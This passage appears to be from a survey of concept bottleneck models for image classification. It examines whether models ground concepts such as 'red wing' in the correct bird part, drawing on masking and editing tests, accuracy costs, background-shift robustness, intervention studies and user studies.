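Masking measures the score itself, so it doesn't need a map. But it can miss a cue that the model uses. Take the earlier score, min(1, w + h), and compare it with two simpler predictors:

| Hidden part | Wing only | Either wing or crown | Crown only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle predictor reads both the wing and the crown, but either one is enough, so its output doesn't change when only one is hidden. Hiding only the wing therefore can't distinguish it from the last predictor, which never uses the wing. Hiding both parts reveals the redundancy, but a real bird may have many parts that are each enough. With ten such parts, there are 1,024 combinations to hide or leave visible. Hiding everything except one part is quicker. The middle predictor still outputs 1 when only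 the crown is visible, which a grounded "red wing" score shouldn't do.

A small response to masking can also mean that the model is robust. If a patch covers most of the wing but leaves a few red feathers visible, a good model should still predict a red wing.

This limits what we can conclude from the tail test by Raman and colleagues. Even large masks mostly left the tail scores unchanged, which shows that the models didn't need the tail, but they may still have used it when it was visible.

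### What a patch adds to the picture

A patch changes the evidence as well as removing it. Black pixels over a wing may raise the score for "black wing", and a patch cut to the wing's outline still reveals its shape. Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled their masks with the average colour, so black pixels were probably not the main reason for their findings.

Blurring has the opposite problem because it can leave the evidence in place. It removes a wing's stripes but not its colour. Many of CUB's concepts are colours, so the audit's blur test probably understates how much some scores depend on the right part. This can't fully explain the concept embedding model's weak response, though, because Raman and colleagues got a similar result with masks that did remove the colour.

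Masked photographs also look unlike anything in the training data, so a score may fall because the picture is strange, whichever part the patch covers. Binder and colleagues filled their patches from a blurred copy of the image to keep the masked image closer to an ordinary photograph. Hiding an unrelated part of similar size as a control also helps.

As another remedy, Furby and colleagues (2023) suggested removing a concept from the images and retraining the model, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. This measures how much information a part contains, but it doesn't test grounding. Suppose the original model read "red wing" only from the wing. After retraining on birds with hidden wings, it could learn to use the crown and score just as well. With class-level labels, nearly every part would appear unnecessary.

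### Changing the part instead of hiding it

Changing a wing's colour can reveal a difference between predictors that hiding the wing doesn't. Suppose one predictor uses the wing whenever it is visible and the crown otherwise, while another outputs 1 if it detects either a red wing or a black crown. If a patch hides the wing of a bird with red wings and a black crown, both predictors still output 1. If someone instead paints the wing blue and leaves the crown black, the first outputs 0, but the second still outputs 1 even though the wing is visibly not red.

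Recolouring the wing also avoids the ambiguity about hidden parts, because the blue wing is visible and "red wing" is false on both readings of the label.

Edits can leave traces too, such as a visible seam around a wing pasted from another photograph. A control edit can measure their effect. The researcher pastes in a blue wing, then repeats the edit with a red wing from a different bird:

effect of colour = fall in score with the blue wing − fall in score with the other red wing

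If the score falls by 0.5 with the blue wing and by 0.2 with the other red wing, the colour accounts for 0.3 of the drop. Changing the crown should have no effect.

An edited bird may still look unlike any bird in the training data. This is unavoidable when two concepts always occurred together in training, because only an image that shows one without the other can separate them.

*SUB* does something similar for CBMs, using generated images of birds. An image generator may change other details along with the attribute, so these images are less strictly controlled than the robot pictures could be. CBMs trained on photographs may also perform poorly on generated images, which could explain why they often failed to detect the new attribute. But it doesn't readily explain why standard CBMs with class-level labels predicted the replaced attribute more often than the new one.

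### Findings that don't rest on one test

Several methods support the claim that CBMs trained on CUB's class-level labels often take a concept from the wrong part of the bird. A saliency map may smear, a mask may miss redundant cues and a generated bird may confuse the network, but these different faults are unlikely to all produce the same false result. The models' confident scores for bills and tails outside the picture also support the claim, and measuring them requires no saliency map or mask.

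Ordinary CBMs' accuracy on random playing cards is further evidence that they can ground their concepts, and this evidence doesn't depend on saliency maps.

Measurements of exactly how well a model grounds its concepts are much less reliable. The share of relevance that falls on the right card or inside a radiologist's outline depends on the saliency method, and so do rankings that compare models using different kinds of map. The evidence that a new training method has fixed the problem is often weaker than the evidence that the problem exists, because much of it relies on pointing scores.

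## What grounding costs and what it gains

Someone who only wants to name birds in photographs like those in the training set has little reason to require grounding, because a shortcut that works in training also works on those photographs. Grounding matters more when the inputs differ from the training data, when people want to correct a concept, or when they must decide whether to trust a prediction. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of grounding more thoroughly than these benefits.

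### The price of each constraint

Accuracies from different datasets aren't comparable, so each row below compares a constrained model with the nearest unconstrained one.

| Constraint | Study | Label accuracy without → with | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image patches | Saralajew and colleagues | 72% → 43% | Nothing extra |
| Part positions in the loss | Ramachandram | 86.4% → 88.5% | Positions in 27 photographs and a table linking concepts to parts |
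| Alignment losses on prototypes | Huang, Song and colleagues | Almost unchanged | A list of concepts sorted by body part |
| Lesion outlines in the loss | Patrício and colleagues | 86.0% → 85.5% | Outlines of lesions |
| CLIP scores at 49 positions | Benou and Riklin Raviv | 74.3% → 74.4% | 49 CLIP runs per training photograph |
| Separate face parts with prototypes | Colamonaco and colleagues | 84.0% → 83.0% | A segmentation network |

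Only the small patches reduced accuracy by much. SALF-CBM, the model by Benou and Riklin Raviv, was only half a percentage point less accurate than even an ordinary network on CUB (76.2% against 76.7%) when neither model had a sparse final layer. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Its main drawback is computing time. Running CLIP 49 times on each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs takes about 63 million runs, though developers only have to do this once.

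Design effort is harder to measure. Ramachandram's method needs a list of parts that every image shares, and he says it best suits single objects in a standard pose, such as birds, faces or cars in catalogue photographs. A street scene has no fixed set of parts or standard layout.

### Why two studies of the same birds disagree

On CUB, Ramachandram found no loss of accuracy, while Saralajew and colleagues found a loss of 29 points. The backbone is probably the main reason for the difference. Ramachandram's part queries read DINOv3 vectors, which may already describe the rest of the bird, so moving the attention to the wing needn't remove much information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet-33, whose small patches do remove much of that information.

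The label predictors also had different amounts of information. Ramachandram trained his most accurate model jointly on 312 concepts, while Saralajew and colleagues used 112 concepts and no label loss. Ramachandram's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 69.7% when he trained sequentially on 112 concepts. That drop accounts for 19 of the 46 points between his model and BagNet-33. He attributes part of it to the missing attributes, many of which are rare and good at distinguishing species.

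The labels differed too, but this doesn't explain the remaining gap. Ramachandram used instance-level labels, and BagNet-33 did worse with those than with class-level ones.

The two studies also define success differently. Ramachandram measured whether attention peaked on the right part, but the model could still have used evidence from elsewhere. Saralajew and colleagues excluded evidence from outside the patch, but with class-level labels their model still read many body concepts from the head. We therefore can't take either zero or 29 points as the loss from grounding a concept score.

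### New backgrounds

Some of the accuracy that a constraint removes may come from shortcuts that would fail on other data. Koh and colleagues tested one such shortcut, relying on the background, with a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out of CUB's photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. Each species had its own kind of scene in the training images, but they shuffled the scenes among species in the test images, so a robin might appear against the sky in training and on a grassy plain in the test.

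| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | none measured |
| Joint CBM | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The CBMs' error rate was 13 to 15 points lower than the ordinary network's. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts it poorly. But the CBMs' concept error was still about twice as high as on ordinary CUB, with roughly eight wrong concepts per bird instead of four. Some of that increase may be because the pasted pictures are harder to read.

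This is evidence for having a bottleneck but not for grounding its concepts, since the experiment didn't compare grounded concepts with ungrounded ones. Koh and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary set of concepts wouldn't necessarily make a model more robust.

Results on Waterbirds support that warning. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that concepts describing the bird were enough for robust classification when backgrounds changed. Models that used only background concepts lost 7.5 to 11.7 points on the hardest combinations of bird and background. Grounding can help here only if the concepts remain good evidence for the label. A "water" score read from the water is perfectly grounded, but it is bad evidence that the bird is a waterbird.

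Deleting the background concepts after training didn't work well either. In one model, deleting them without retraining raised accuracy by 39.7 points for land birds on water but lowered it by 53.2 points for waterbirds on water.

Later models have done better on TravelingBirds without location labels. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% species accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the best of Koh and colleagues' CBMs. Its model learns how concepts and labels go together, and the paper suggests that the model can use these relationships to correct doubtful concepts. That means inferring one concept from others, which is close to the opposite of grounding. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) also claims stable accuracy on TravelingBirds, using a method that separates concept features from irrelevant ones, again without location labels.

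A harsher test replaces everything behind the bird with randomly coloured noise. *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) gives these species accuracies:

| Model | Original photographs | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 78.3% | 30.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 80.4% | 40.2% |
| DOT-CBM | 85.3% | 67.5% |
| OTF-CBM (the paper's own model) | 89.9% | 82.0% |

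In a background test, DOT-CBM, which matches concepts to image patches, kept 79% of its accuracy, while the standard CBM kept 38%. This is the best evidence so far that tying concepts to places in the image makes a model more robust. But the models differ in other ways, including a separate mechanism in DOT-CBM that favours the foreground. All these background tests also leave the bird intact, so a model that read every wing concept from the head could pass them.

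*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares an ordinary ResNet50 with a post-hoc CBM on the same type of network, using geometric and semantic alterations to images. The bottleneck changed which alterations the model was sensitive to, but didn't make it more robust to all of them.

Testing whether a model can distinguish the wing from the head requires new combinations of attributes, such as the European goldfinch with a black crown in *SUB*. A part-grounded CBM should do well on such birds, but no one seems to have published results for one.

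### A true correction that makes the prediction worse

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs of species A and B, and a CBM uses two yes/no concepts, "curved beak" and "striped wing". A curved beak is visible in 60% of the A photographs and 40% of the B photographs. Striped wings are visible in 90% of A and 10% of B. Within each species, the two concepts are independent.

The model correctly reads "striped wing" from the wing, but it reads "curved beak" from the markings on the head. It outputs "yes" for "curved beak" on 98% of A and 2% of B. Class-level labels would encourage this, because the majority vote labels every A as having a curved beak and every B as having a straight one.

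The label predictor f learns from these scores that species A is 98/2 = 49 times as likely as B when the score for "curved beak" is "yes", and 9 times as likely when the score for "striped wing" is "yes".

Suppose a bird of species A has striped wings and a straight beak. The model outputs "yes" for both concepts, so the odds are 49 × 9 = 441 to 1, and f gives species A a probability of 99.8%. A person sees that the beak is straight and changes its score to "no". The odds fall to (2/98) × 9 ≈ 0.18 to 1.

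| Model | "Curved beak" | "Striped wing" | Probability of species A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded, before the correction | yes | yes | 99.8% |
| Ungrounded, after the correction | no | yes | 15.5% |
| Grounded | no | yes | 85.7% |

The person was right about the beak, but the correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. A grounded model would have output "no" from the start. Its f would have learned that a straight beak is only weak evidence against species A, with odds of 40/60. The final odds for species A would then be (40/60) × 9 = 6.

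Independent training, which fits f on the concept labels, avoids this only if those labels describe each photograph. With class-level labels, f would still learn to predict species A whenever the beak is curved.

Standard tests of interventions on CUB would not reveal the problem, because they use the class-level label in place of a person's correction. For the bird in the example, that label is "curved beak", so the simulated correction changes nothing and the prediction stays right. Koh and colleagues replaced only concepts that were visible in the photograph. They still call their CUB results optimistic, because the simulation assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

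### Interventions on real models

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing grounded and ungrounded models. Its model computes a map for each concept and derives the concept scores from these maps. Replacing the predicted values of up to 110 concepts on CUB with their true values reduced SL-CBM's errors but made two earlier CBMs worse. The researchers attribute this difference to SL-CBM's better use of location.

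A simpler explanation is that SL-CBM also predicted the concepts much better, with a concept accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 69.4% and 59.2% for the other two. Its f therefore learned from scores closer to the true values. It also isn't clear that SL-CBM was better grounded. On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlined attributes, its concept maps overlapped the outlines by 16.2%, slightly less than the 17.1% for one rival model. It scored highest on a version of the measure that doesn't penalise a map for missing part of the outline. On CUB, the researchers didn't compare the maps with annotated parts.

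Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tried to organise the network's internal features instead. Their loss encourages the features to form groups that are active together. They score how far each group serves one concept and how far each concept's features lie in one group. On CUB, the combined score rose from 0.50 for a standard CBM to 0.62, and species accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.7%, though each model was trained only once. Models with better scores tended to respond more to corrections and to be less sensitive to the background. But Huang, Lai and Yue point out that well-organised features need not be grounded in the right visual evidence, and a group of "wing" features could still respond to the head.

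Ramachandram simulated correcting the concepts of one body part at a time. The size of the effect tracked the number of concepts assigned to the part rather than how well attention located it. The version with the position prior pointed much more accurately than the baseline without it, but responded to the corrections in much the same way.

Leakage complicates all such comparisons. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, and attributes this to irrelevant information in the concept representations. A model whose error rises when its concepts are corrected may therefore be leaky, ungrounded or both.

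No published study seems to compare interventions on models that differ only in grounding. Saralajew and colleagues say they didn't test interventions. Ramachandram's model, trained with and without the location loss, would be a good pair to compare because the loss made such a large difference to pointing accuracy. People would have to make the corrections by looking at each photograph.

### What people do with concepts

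In practice, someone also has to notice that a concept is wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people work with CBMs in two experiments with 705 participants. People judged whether emails were fraudulent in one experiment and sorted photographs of sparrows into two species in the other. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some saw the answer and the model's six concepts, and some could also change those concepts.

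| Help with the emails | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Model's answer | 81% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% |

The differences between the three groups with help were not statistically significant. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This difference was only just significant, but it is the kind of benefit CBMs are meant to provide. Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs improve accuracy only when people find the task difficult, can identify the concepts easily and interact with the model. They also found signs that wrong concept scores reduce trust.

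The concepts appeared as coloured boxes, blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The boxes didn't show where in the photograph the concept was, so people could check a score against the photograph but not the evidence behind the score. If "striped chest" is blue and the chest is striped, nothing looks wrong, even if the model read the stripes from the head.

Two other user studies involved models that locate their concepts, but neither tested people's decisions. For SALF-CBM, Benou and Riklin Raviv showed 25 people the five images that most activated a concept neuron and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept and whether the neuron's name described it. SALF-CBM's neurons scored better than those of an ordinary network, which suggests that the neurons' names fit. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), 20 people per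 concept saw attention maps for concepts the model had found by itself and chose phrases to describe the highlighted regions. They mostly agreed with one another, so the regions were recognisable.

No one seems to have tested whether showing people where a model read each concept helps them catch errors or trust the model only when they should. A study could extend Bogani and colleagues' design by adding a group that also sees these locations. It should include cases where the map looks right but the score depends on another part of the bird, because a convincing map could make people accept predictions they would otherwise question.
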